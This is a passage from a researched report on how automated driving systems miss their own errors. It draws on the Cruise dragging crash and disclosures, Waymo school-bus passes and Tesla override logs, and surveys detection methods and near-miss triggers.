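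A 5.6-degree turn of the steering wheel is also much gentler than the steering dive in the running example, so a trigger set for violent movements might have missed it. A monitor checking the car's position would have needed the lane's true location to detect the error, and the driving software had got that location wrong.

### A collision in the wrong category

Software can also detect an event but misclassify it. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver struck a pedestrian on 5th Street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). Cruise (2024) later released two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told the authorities.

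The car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute before it hit her. But after the Nissan struck her first, the car's software identified her only intermittently, and it last identified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before the car hit her. By then she was lying in the road, and the car's lidar could detect little more than one raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane.

The collision software used the pedestrian's last tracked position to work out which part of the car had been hit. That position wrongly placed her beside the car when she was in front of it, so the software registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but for a side impact the software chose a less severe response and tried to pull over at the edge of the road.

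Exponent timed the sequence from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer to the right |
| 0 s | It hits her at about 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a first stop |
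| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 s | Traction control responds to the resistance of her body |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds makes the software order an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

During the pull-over the car reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first contact either. To avoid it, the car would have had to start braking by the moment she landed in its lane. But Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

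The software got the impact location wrong, and it also used a map that mislabelled the edge of the car's lane. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the software rejected it as a stopping place because of the map error. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite the misclassified impact.

Cruise's engineers had allowed for uncertainty about what a car might hit. The collision software treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a person, so its difficulty identifying the pedestrian did not affect the choice of manoeuvre. The engineers had not included a similar safeguard against mistakes about where the impact occurred.

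The car had evidence that could have corrected the mistake. A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view until the car stopped, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was rotating differently from the others, which put it into a "degraded state", a category Cruise used for system malfunctions. From the software's labels alone, the car appeared to have been in a side collision and then developed a technical problem.

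### What Cruise told the authorities

Cruise staff corrected the software's description of the crash within hours. Quinn Emanuel found that an engineer had examined data from the company's remote assistance centre and worked out that the car had probably moved one or two car lengths with the pedestrian underneath. He posted a message about it at 3.45 in the morning, a little over six hours after the crash. At 6.28, staff received a link to a 45-second video from nine cameras. More than 100 employees had information about the dragging before the company briefed officials that day.

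In its meetings with the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise did not explain that the car had pulled over or dragged the pedestrian. Staff had planned to play the full video and wait for questions, but a poor internet connection interrupted it. At least two participants in the NHTSA meeting said the presenter paused the video after the initial impact and never resumed it. NHTSA received the complete file that afternoon.

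The DMV said the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full version, but a forensic examination of the presenter's computer did not settle the question. Cruise employees said the city's police, fire and transport agencies saw the full video without interruption and discussed the dragging with them.

NHTSA required a written description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise's first report, filed the next day, did not mention that the car had pulled over, dragging the pedestrian. In its ten-day report, Cruise repeated that account and said there were no updates. The paralegal who prepared both reports said he had not known about the dragging when he filed the first one. Only the third report, filed on 3 November after GM had pressed for fuller disclosure, mentioned that the car had pulled the pedestrian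 forward. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

Cruise was less open with the press. For hours after senior staff had discussed the dragging, its communications team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards the authorities, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators. Some of its evidence fits that conclusion less well, as some employees recalled a colleague's relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. The firm interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. According to the safety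 engineer Philip Koopman (2024), many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

Cruise's staff were looking through the data at 3.45 in the morning and quickly found out what had happened, because a person was badly hurt and some 200 colleagues had joined the online incident room. If the sudden swerve only brushed a wheel against the kerb and the software recorded it as a pothole, nobody would search the data so urgently.

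### Rules the software does not check

A monitor can check whether a car has obeyed a rule only if the software represents everything the rule refers to. For a speed limit, that means the limit and the car's speed. The rule on school buses is harder to check. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. The software has to recognise the bus, read the state of its lights and arm, work out from the car's direction whether the rule applies, and wait until the signals end.

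If any of these elements is missing, the system may treat the bus like any other large stationary vehicle, and driving slowly round one is normally good driving. The manoeuvre involves no impact, hard braking or departure from the planned path.

Waymo, another operator of driverless taxis, had this problem in 2025. In Atlanta, a bystander's video showed one of its cars driving round a school bus that had stopped with its signals on. The car had stopped first, so it would have passed a test that checked only for stopping. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras to catch drivers who pass illegally, the school district counted 19 cases involving Waymo cars in the first months of the school year.

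So the public evidence came from outside the cars. Waymo's engineers may still have known about the problem, since a company can find one in its own data without announcing it. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles. The district said that some of the passes had happened after an earlier software update meant to prevent them. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

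The bus cameras had an advantage because the district had installed them to enforce this particular rule, and the bus's own equipment registers when its stop arm is out. A robotaxi has to infer this from a camera image, perhaps from an awkward angle, and if it infers wrongly, its compliance check will rely on the same mistake.

The Cruise crash is a smaller example of something the software did not represent. Exponent found that the car had predicted the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian and checked whether either would conflict with its own, but its path planning had not accounted for the possibility that the two might collide with each other. Exponent listed the failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter the car's lane as a contributing factor, though it doubted that a human driver could have avoided hitting her.

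For the steering dive, the missing rule might be that a lane on a straight road does not suddenly bend towards the verge. Human drivers apply this rule without thinking. Programmers can write it into the software, but they have to allow for roadworks, where lanes do shift abruptly and a car that did not follow them would be dangerous.

### When the driver's correction hides the cause

With driver assistance, a driver who intervenes to prevent damage also changes the record. Suppose the system turns the wheel to the right, and 0.8 seconds later the driver pulls it back hard enough to end automated control. The driver pulls too far, and the car hits a post on the opposite side of the road two seconds after the system began to turn. The record would correctly show that the driver had been in control for 1.2 seconds and steered the car into the post, but the system's turn started the sequence.

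A hurried reader can mistake a stored "driver override" for the cause of an event, even when there was no crash. The Mountain View driver left unusually good evidence of this problem. On 19 March 2018, four days before his death, he told a friend in a message written in Chinese that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". He named the place where Route 85 separates from the highway. His family also told investigators that the car had steered towards the gore there many times.

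The NTSB found two matching events in the car's data, on 27 February and 19 March. In both, Autopilot steered left and the driver, with his hands on the wheel, steered back to the right within two seconds. The log contained no position data, so investigators inferred the location from his usual route and the time of day. They searched only 15 days of data, and only between nine and ten in the morning, so they may have missed other events.

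The log and the message agree on the date and the direction of the swerve, which is strong evidence that the system had made much the same error before. Neither had led anyone to correct the error. When the car was in for service between 6 and 12 March, the recorded complaint was about the navigation system and a cruise control that would not work. Staff wrote that they could not reproduce the problem, and later could not remember the conversation. It is still uncertain whether the driver told them about the steering.

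An automatic report of the February override might have reached Tesla more than three weeks before the fatal crash. It would have been useful only if it included the steering movement that came before the driver's correction and somebody recognised that movement as an error. Tesla tried 13 times between 14 and 23 March to send the car a software update, and each attempt failed because of poor wireless connectivity. The same problem might have stopped the car from sending a report of the second override, on 19 March.

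Cases are harder to settle when the driver's account and the car's data seem to conflict over whether the driver or the software steered first. In 2025 a Tesla ran off a road in Alabama and overturned. Its driver said FSD had swerved without warning, and the argument that followed was about which of them had started the turn.

Power steering systems commonly measure the driver's force by the twist in a short bar between the steering wheel and the mechanism that turns the front wheels. The bar twists when the driver turns the steering wheel, but also when the motor turns the mechanism while the driver holds the steering wheel still. A high reading therefore shows that the driver and the mechanism were working against each other, but not which of them started it.

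The direction of the driver's force on the wheel helps show whether the driver is steering into a turn or resisting it. With frequent readings of force, wheel angle and motor command, an engineer could usually tell which changed first, but at two readings per second, the whole change may fall between two entries. A resisting driver can also push hard enough to end automated control after the car has begun to turn, which leaves an override in the log just before the car leaves the road. A driver who pulled the wheel by accident could leave a very similar entry.

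A detailed log could show whether FSD was engaged, when it disengaged and whether it had commanded a turn, but not why the driver's hands moved. Without video, it also could not show whether there was anything on the road to avoid. If the software did command the turn, no one could explain the mistake unless the log also included the planned path and the lane estimate.

### Crashes between other road users

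A steering dive can cause a crash between other vehicles. Suppose the car swerves across the edge of its lane and back, and a driver behind brakes sharply and is hit by a lorry. If the lorry hits four seconds after the dive, a car travelling at 100 km/h is about 110 metres past the place where it swerved. A rear camera may have recorded the crash, but driving software has little need to keep tracking vehicles that no longer affect the car's path, and even less need to check whether the car's own swerve made one of them brake.

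Under NHTSA's letter to Tesla, such a crash counts even if somebody only alleges that the Tesla contributed. An allegation may be all there is to start from. The police would find two damaged vehicles and a driver who remembers another car swerving, and perhaps nobody at the scene would know that car's registration number or whether a person was steering it.

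## Ways to detect events the driving system did not recognise

When the driving software's own checks miss an error, the evidence has to come from another source, such as the car's movement, the driver's reaction, the output of a second program, later camera images or a witness's account. All of these sources miss some errors and raise some false alarms, so developers need to know which of them tend to fail on the same occasions.

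### The car's movement

An accelerometer measures the car's acceleration in each direction, and a gyroscope measures its yaw rate, or how fast it turns about a vertical axis. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. On a motorway slip road, sideways acceleration can be high but builds up over several seconds, so the jerk is low. In the steering dive, sideways acceleration might reach 0.4 g in 0.4 seconds, a jerk of about 10 metres per second cubed. At 100 km/h, the yaw rate would climb to about 8 degrees per second in the same time.

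In *Automatic Unusual Driving Event Identification for Dependable Self-Driving*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested how well such signals pick out unusual events. Ten people drove for more than 120 hours in Los Angeles with cameras that contained motion sensors. A swerve appears in gyroscope data as two peaks in opposite directions, a short time apart. The software found 981 swerves and scored each by the height of the peak, the duration and the abruptness of the change. The researchers reviewed the top tenth, 98 swerves, and judged that something had surprised the driver in 27. Ranking by height alone would have found only 13, since lane changes also produce high peaks. A stricter cutoff left only about 20 swerves, of which 63 per cent were real surprises.

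People were driving, so these swerves were reactions to things like a piece of tyre on the road, not software errors. If a driving system suddenly steered to one side and the driver corrected it, the swerve would have the same shape, with one peak to the right and one to the left.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides thresholds from real driving in cars with driver assistance. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and screened 5,781 of them for signs of danger. The most extreme 2 per cent had a yaw acceleration above about 0.16 radians per second squared, or a steering wheel turning faster than about 81 degrees per second. The dive, at roughly 0.35 radians per second squared, would exceed the yaw threshold, but at 0.4 g it would fall below a separate limit of 0.5 g for total horizontal acceleration.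 These tests cover the seconds after automated control ends, so they would mostly measure how hard the driver pulled the car back. To detect the system's own turn, a developer would have to apply them to the seconds before control ends as well.

Motion sensors work in the dark and don't depend on the lane estimate. They detect gentle errors poorly, such as the one in Mountain View, and cannot show whether a violent movement was justified.

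### The driver's reaction

A driver who counter-steers, brakes or switches the system off is judging the road by eye, independently of the car's cameras. But most takeovers have nothing to do with an error. In Wang and Zhou's collection, 60 per cent of takeovers came with a turn (4,192), a stop at a light or sign (3,090) or a lane change (2,581). After reviewing the video and signals, the researchers kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver continued in the lane or behind another vehicle.

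Takeovers are difficult to sort even with video. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the earlier labels, the two sets of labels matched in 79 per cent of cases. The researchers also reviewed 749 takeovers that had passed at least one danger threshold. In 323 the car was closing fast on a vehicle ahead, while 58 involved poorly visible lane lines and 20 an abnormal swaying path. Steering errors may therefore be a small minority even among these takeovers, although the mix depends partly on the thresholds chosen.

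Some researchers have tried to sort takeovers automatically. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) describes an earlier study that used clustering to sort 739 takeovers by 16 Tesla and Cadillac drivers into four groups: normal, braking, accelerating and evasive. The steering dive would probably fall into the evasive group, along with swerves around debris. *DRARL* (2025) addresses whether the driving software's decisions gave the driver a reason to intervene. To test for false positives, the researchers treated each of 2,400 frames of normal driving as if the driver had taken over casually. A good classifier should find no fault with the software in any of them.

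The order of events, which was disputed after the Alabama crash, helps to distinguish a dive from a driver's own manoeuvre. Checking it requires data from before automated control ended. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers with braking or steering that Wang and Zhou studied, the driver had begun to act while the system was still engaged, though typically only 0.08 seconds before it disengaged. A snapshot that started at disengagement would leave out the system's turn and, in most cases, the start of the driver's response.

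### Disagreement with a second model or an earlier plan

A second lane detector can check the first if it has its own camera and neural network. Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) checked factory systems this way in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, using the vision model from openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. Their data came from *OpenLKA* (2025), which covers 389 hours of driving in 62 production vehicle models.

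The car's offset from the lane centre is half the sum of the distances to the two lane lines, with left as negative and right as positive. If the left line is at −1.35 metres and the right line at +2.15, the result is 0.4, so the car is 0.4 metres left of centre. The researchers counted any offset over 0.25 metres as an anomaly and any over 0.65 metres as a critical failure.

One of their cases closely resembles the steering dive. On a pale road with white lines, a car drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left, almost out of its lane, as a large truck passed on that side, and the driver took over. The factory system had trouble finding the lines, and the second model's measurements showed how far the car had strayed.

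In clear conditions on nearly straight roads, the cars strayed up to 0.2 metres from the centre, only 5 centimetres short of the anomaly threshold. The study also counts every disengagement of lane keeping as a critical failure, which would include a driver switching it off before a turn. The second model can also be wrong, since worn paint is hard for any camera to see. If openpilot were steering the car, its vision model would be used to check its own output.

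Comparing each planned path with the one before can reveal errors the driving system did not recognise, and it needs no extra hardware. Planning software computes a new path several times a second, and each path covers the next few seconds, so successive plans overlap. If the plan runs straight ahead and perception then mistakes an asphalt seam for a lane line, the next plan may end two metres further to the right. A jump like this is easy to detect, but a child running into the road causes one as well, so the software also has to check whether there was anything to avoid. The method misses errors that develop slowly, because each plan then differs only slightly from the one before. In 2021, Kuhn and colleagues used sequences of planned paths to predict disengagements.

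Developers can also compare the car's behaviour with a model of human driving. Wang and Zhou used 822 takeovers to fit a braking formula based on "looming", the closing speed divided by the remaining distance. A car closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 50 metres ahead has a looming value of 0.2 per second. They then measured how far looming in the time before takeovers exceeded the formula's prediction for a human driver. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess raised the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter-second by about 20 per cent.

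However, this hardly improved their predictions overall. Their AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, rose from 0.756 to 0.765 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The formula also covers only braking behind another vehicle, so it would not help with the dive.

### Checking with hindsight

A seam in the road 40 metres ahead appears as a thin streak in the image. A second later, at 100 km/h, it is only 12 metres ahead and may be recognisable as tar. Software that analyses a recording can therefore check the earlier lane estimate against one made from the later image. It uses the car's measured movement to place both estimates on the same stretch of road, then measures the gap between them. A gap of 1.5 metres would suggest that the earlier estimate was wrong.

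The developer can run this check on its own computers, with a larger model than the car could carry. The recording has to continue until the car is back in its lane, because during the dive the camera points towards the verge and may lose sight of the real line. Later frames don't help if the seam still looks like paint from close up. The driver's path after the correction then provides another check, since it shows where a person thought the car belonged.

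Human reviewers can also find events the system missed by comparing video with the logged signals. In 97 of the 323 cases of rapid closing, Wang and Zhou found that a vehicle plainly visible ahead was missing from the logged signals, appeared late in them or did not match them. The researchers could not see which vehicle the factory system had chosen to follow, so they could not tell whether it had overlooked the one ahead. A developer would have that data for its own cars and could check.

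### Learned anomaly detectors

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. After training on ordinary driving, it rebuilds familiar scenes much more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a large error suggests that the scene is unlike the training data.

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) built SelfOracle, an early detector based on this principle. They recorded rebuilding errors during normal driving, fitted a statistical curve to them, and set the alarm threshold so that only a small chosen share of the errors in normal driving would exceed it. They then added night, rain and snow, which were absent from the driving software's training data. Across 72 simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77 per cent of collisions and departures from the road,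 up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in normal conditions. The tests all ran in a simple simulator, where bad weather was both the unfamiliar element and the cause of the failures.

Li and colleagues had already applied an autoencoder to real video, as the other half of their system. Their detector ran on a phone at 17 frames per second. They counted a flag as correct if the steering network's error on that image was above the median, so random choice would have scored 50 per cent. By this measure, 71 per cent of the phone's flags were correct, rising to 80 per cent with help from a remote server. For finding the worst tenth of steering errors, the AUROC was 0.64 on the phone alone and 0.75 with the server.

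Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) give more reason for doubt in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They measured how unusual a driving model's internal representation of each scene was, using real drives from the public nuScenes dataset. This novelty score was almost useless for predicting bad plans, with an AUROC of 0.50 or 0.53 depending on the representation. It worked better for a separate model that maps lanes, predicting large errors in lane position with an AUROC of up to 0.73. A driving model can evidently plan badly in familiar surroundings. Repaired asphalt is common, so a novelty detector might well not flag the seam.

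False alarms are another problem, because a car produces many images. *LSRE* (2025) reports that a detector of risky situations raised false alarms in 8.29 per cent of frames during 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. Filtering that used earlier frames reduced this to 0.98 per cent. At an assumed ten frames a second, that is still about 350 falsely flagged frames an hour, although neighbouring frames would often belong to the same alarm.

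*Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tests a detector for failing interactions with other road users. On real recordings of city driving, the detector produced 0.34 false triggers a minute, or about 20 an hour, but this rate is based on only two triggers in less than six minutes. On motorway recordings from a different dataset, the rate was 7.5 a minute. The datasets' different sampling rates make a strict comparison unreliable, but a developer would be unwise to assume that a detector tuned in one setting will work in another.

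### End-to-end driving models

In an end-to-end model, a single neural network handles most of the driving task, so there may be no separate lane estimate or plan to check, but many of these models still output a path. Advani and colleagues examined VAD, a planning model whose path consists of six points covering the next three seconds. They trained a small monitor to detect bad plans from the path, the navigation command (such as "turn left") and the car's own motion. They counted a plan as bad if it strayed more than 2 metres on average from the human driver's path, or if it would have caused a collision that the human avoided.

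The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.90. A monitor that used the model's internal planning data instead reached 0.84, and combining the two brought no clear gain. A developer might therefore be able to run this kind of check on a few numbers sent by telemetry. Setting aside the fifth of frames with the highest risk scores reduced the share of bad plans from 31 per cent of all frames to 17 per cent of those left. This means the monitor caught about 57 per cent of the bad plans and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the good ones.

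In a fleet where bad plans are rare, the same rates would make most flags false. If only one frame in 1,000 contained a bad plan, about one flag in 60 would be correct. The monitor was also weaker on strongly curved paths, where steering matters most. The best AUROC for detecting a sideways error of more than a metre fell to about 0.70 on those paths, and all the monitors were close to chance at detecting an error in direction.

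The researchers' monitor of the lane-mapping model is more relevant to the misread seam. It used features of the predicted lanes, including their smoothness, curvature and width, to predict large position errors, with an AUROC of 0.825. Such a monitor should flag a lane that suddenly narrows or bends towards the verge. However, the researchers scored only predicted lanes that they could match to a real one, so their test would not have counted a nonexistent lane predicted along the seam.

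Distance from a human's path is also a doubtful measure of danger, because a small deviation towards a parked lorry is more dangerous than a large one on an empty road. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports that planned paths were typically 1.2 metres from the human's in simulated drives that ended in a collision, but 2.0 metres in drives that the car completed.

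Some recent models also describe in words what they are about to do, and these descriptions can be compared with the paths the models plan. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia, in scenes reconstructed from real drives. They judged a third of the explanations unreliable, mostly because the text described something not in the scene. In 26 of the 100 outputs with reliable explanations, the path did not match the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

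The best automatic check compared the planned path with both the model's text and a map of the lanes. It scored between 0.65 and 0.82 on F1, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of mismatches found, and false alarms were common. If the model wrote "keep lane" while planning a path to the verge, this check could catch the mismatch. If the model misread the road and wrote that the lane bends right, the text and the path would agree, but both would be wrong.

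### Reports from people

People can report errors that leave no unusual trace in the data, and they can explain why they acted. After a sharp override, a car could let the driver press a button or record a few seconds of speech, then attach the response to the snapshot. Otherwise, engineers may have only a complaint written that evening about a swerve "somewhere after the bridge". The Mountain View driver's message to a friend was useful to investigators because it included a day and a place.

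Robotaxi passengers feel a swerve but may have been looking at their phones, so they cannot always tell whether there was a reason for it. Police usually arrive after a crash or stop a car for an offence, so they hear of few near misses. Other road users see or record things that the car's sensors and software miss, as in the cases of the Atlanta bystander and the Austin school bus cameras, but they need a way to find out whom to contact.

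Most people who experience a harmless swerve will probably not report it. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent did. A single swerve would almost certainly go unreported, but if 100 cars swerved at the same seam in the road, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Human reports are therefore better at revealing repeated errors than isolated ones. They still need checking against the data, because a driver who leaned on the wheel by accident may sincerely blame the system.

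### Which pair would have caught the dive

The table assumes that the car has driver assistance, mistakes the seam for a lane line, and returns to its lane when the driver counter-steers after about a second.

| Source | What it would register | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Movement sensors | A sharp turn to the right, then one to the left | A swerve round debris looks the same |
| Driver's reaction | Strong force against the system's turn | The driver may have had another reason |
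| Second lane model | The car leaving a lane that runs straight on | The second model may misread the seam too |
| Earlier plan | A sudden jump in the planned path | A child in the road also causes a jump |
| Hindsight | A lane line that later images do not confirm | The seam may look like paint from close up |
| Anomaly detector | Probably nothing | Repaired asphalt is a familiar sight |
| Driver's report | "It steered towards the verge" | Most drivers will not send one |

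The best pair of signals is the driver's counter-steering and a second lane model. Counter-steering shows that the driver objected to the turn, and the lane model shows that the road layout did not require it. If the car had swerved to avoid a child, its path would still have differed from the lane model's output, but the driver would probably not have steered against it. Combining counter-steering with movement sensors adds much less, because pulling hard on the wheel itself produces a sharp movement.

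Suppose again that one in ten sharp takeovers follows a system error, so that 1,000 takeovers include 100 errors. If the second lane model disagrees with the car's path in 80 of those, and in 5 per cent of the other 900, then flagging only takeovers where the two disagree yields 125 events, 64 per cent of which involve errors. Flagging every sharp takeover would lower that share to 10 per cent. But if the second model tends to misread the lane in the same way and disagrees in only 20 of the 100 errors, the other 80 are missed. Some of them could still be found in hindsight, provided the car had saved the images.

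### When nobody is at the wheel

A driverless car has no driver whose corrections could reveal a mistake. In *BATON*, a study of 1,793 takeovers in 162 hours of real driving with driver assistance, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a driver would take over within the next three seconds. At a rate of one false alarm an hour, the best model caught 28 per cent of takeovers when it could use the driver's steering and pedal inputs. Without those inputs, and with data that stopped at least a second before the driver acted, no model caught more than 2 per cent.

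A dive might still be detectable without a driver. It lasts about a second, so the cut-off would have removed most or all of it from the data. But the result suggests that software cannot easily replace a driver's judgement by looking at the general situation. Openpilot's driving model already estimates how likely its driver is to disengage. On the few drives that had recorded these estimates, they scored 0.29, on a scale where random guessing would score 0.12 and perfect prediction 1.

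The car's own correction could replace part of the missing signal. Once the seam ends or the camera sees it more clearly, the software may find the real lane again and steer back, producing the same two opposite peaks in the gyroscope data as a driver's correction. A second lane model could then confirm that the lane had been straight. On a robotaxi with lidar, another check could measure where the paved surface ends and flag any planned path that crosses that edge.

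Developers can also compare the car's path with those of other vehicles at the same place, ideally ones driven by people. Sudden braking by the vehicle behind may be a further clue, if the rear sensors recorded it. A passenger's complaint can help developers find the relevant minute of data, but some trips have no passengers. A gentle drift that the car never corrects would produce no sharp movement and perhaps no complaint. To find it, developers would need to compare the car's position with an independent lane model or map throughout the journey.

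## Which events are worth sending to the developer

A developer can detect many steering dives by combining the driver's counter-steering with a second lane model. But cars produce many unusual events, and the developer must decide beforehand which ones justify an upload and an engineer's time. It could select events that caused harm, nearly caused harm, differed from the driving system's predictions, or contradicted a claim in the system's safety argument, but not all of these criteria would select a steering dive.

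### Actual harm

Harm is the easiest criterion to apply, because airbag inflation is unambiguous and few people would dispute that a crash deserves attention. By this criterion, the dive isn't worth sending, since it caused no injury or damage.

Developers who wait for harm can also miss many crashes. In April 2024 NHTSA closed EA22-002, its investigation of Autopilot in about two million Teslas. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024), the closing summary, covers 956 crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the car hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In another 145 the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111 it left the road after the driver had inadvertently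 switched off the automatic steering.

These counts do not give a reliable crash rate, because Tesla did not know about every crash. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla largely received data only for crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device: an airbag, a seat-belt pre-tensioner or the mechanism that raises the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. The car also needed a mobile connection and an antenna that survived the impact. NHTSA found that airbags deployed in only 18 per cent of police-reported US crashes in 2021.

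That figure covers vehicles of all makes, so it is not Tesla's detection rate. A seat-belt pre-tensioner may fire in a crash that doesn't deploy the airbags, which would raise the share of crashes Tesla detects, while poor cellular coverage and broken antennas would lower it. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that telemetry had not reported to Tesla. Most of the other makers it questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes, so they may have known even less about their own systems.

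Tesla typically publishes its crash rates as miles driven per deployment of a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag. If a car swerves and scrapes along a guard rail for a long distance without setting off such a device, it would not count as a crash in those figures.

Problems with Tesla's crash reporting continued after EA22-002. In October 2025, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it was auditing the company's compliance with crash-reporting rules. The agency had found numerous reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. Late telemetry could cause such delays, but so could slow review, late customer complaints or the labelling problems that Tesla has described. It remains unclear whether Tesla has widened its trigger since 2024 to include milder crashes.

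Authorities also use harm to set priorities. NHTSA closed an inquiry into Teslas that slowed suddenly at higher speeds with nothing ahead in their lane, partly because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect. An agency that may have to press for a recall has good reason to look for demonstrated harm, but a developer can act on weaker evidence because its first step is only to have an engineer look at a recording.

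### Near misses

Near-crashes are much more common than crashes. In the 100-Car study, Virginia Tech researchers fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors for about a year. They recorded 82 crashes, 761 near-crashes, in which someone had to brake or steer hard to avoid a collision, and 8,295 incidents that needed a milder response. A developer that collected only the crashes would have received less than 1 per cent of these events. People were driving these cars, so the ratios may not hold for automated steering.

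Near misses can also reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Minimum Dataset Specification* separates lagging measures, such as collisions, from leading measures, which can indicate a risk earlier. TRL recommended trigger thresholds for both, but suggested a wider review with stakeholders before finalising them. NHTSA has declined to require near-miss reports, though developers can still collect them.

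It is harder to decide how near a miss was. Researchers at the University of Warwick and Jaguar Land Rover (2024) point out that potential harm is difficult to quantify when no harm occurs. They add that few metrics detect near misses, and even fewer datasets label them. ISO's *Naturalistic driving studies* (2018) gives researchers a common vocabulary for annotating them, with terms such as "evasive manoeuvre", "proximity conflict" and "single-vehicle conflict". The steering dive would probably be a single-vehicle conflict, since it involves no other road user.

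The severity of a sudden swerve depends on the space beside the car. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.85 metres on each side. If sideways acceleration to the right builds to 0.4 g in 0.4 seconds and stays there, the right-hand wheels reach the edge line after about 0.85 seconds and are about 0.4 metres past it after one second. The driver still has room to recover at that point if the road has a hard shoulder, but if there is a ditch, the car may already be leaving the road.

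Under a near-miss criterion, the same software error would count as dangerous in one place and mild in another. The criterion identifies which drivers came closest to injury, but it is a poor guide to which errors to fix, because software that misreads a seam in the road beside a hard shoulder can also misread one beside a ditch.

### The dispute over a time-to-collision trigger

Time to collision (TTC) is a common measure of how near a miss was. FAME's *Time to collision (TTC)* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, defines it as the time before a collision would happen if the speeds of those involved did not change, taking their paths into account. For two vehicles in the same lane at constant speeds, the formula is:

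TTC = distance between them ÷ difference in speed

A car travelling at 100 km/h, 40 metres behind a lorry travelling at 80 km/h, closes the gap at 5.6 metres per second, which gives a time to collision (TTC) of 7.2 seconds.

Ordinary driving can produce very low time-to-collision (TTC) values. Suppose a car brakes steadily at 3 metres per second squared and stops 2 metres behind a stationary vehicle. When it is 4 metres away, it is moving at about 3.5 metres per second, so its TTC is just under 1.2 seconds. A trigger set at 1.5 seconds would fire during this uneventful stop because TTC does not account for the car's braking. A developer could exclude low speeds or also require hard braking, but each condition might exclude some real near misses.

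In 2025 a UN working group considered whether a low time to collision (TTC) should make a car's Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) save a detailed recording. Such a trigger would determine what the car stores, but the developer would still need a way to obtain the data. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the papers in the discussion, including one on near misses and proximity conflicts that the United Kingdom submitted in January. By the end of September, the European Commission and fka, a German engineering company, had analysed how a version called "Euclidean TTC" would work in various scenarios.

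CLEPA and OICA, which represent parts suppliers and carmakers, submitted their position on a TTC-triggered data element on 31 October. On 5 November the Commission submitted a proposal to define and apply the trigger, and the two associations submitted amendments to the draft rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, all three papers were for a session on 6 November. SAE contributed a paper on thresholds later that month. On 2 December the Commission submitted two more papers, one on the trigger's definition and the other on "Euclidean and predicted" TTC. So after several months the group was still discussing both how to measure TTC and where to set the limit.

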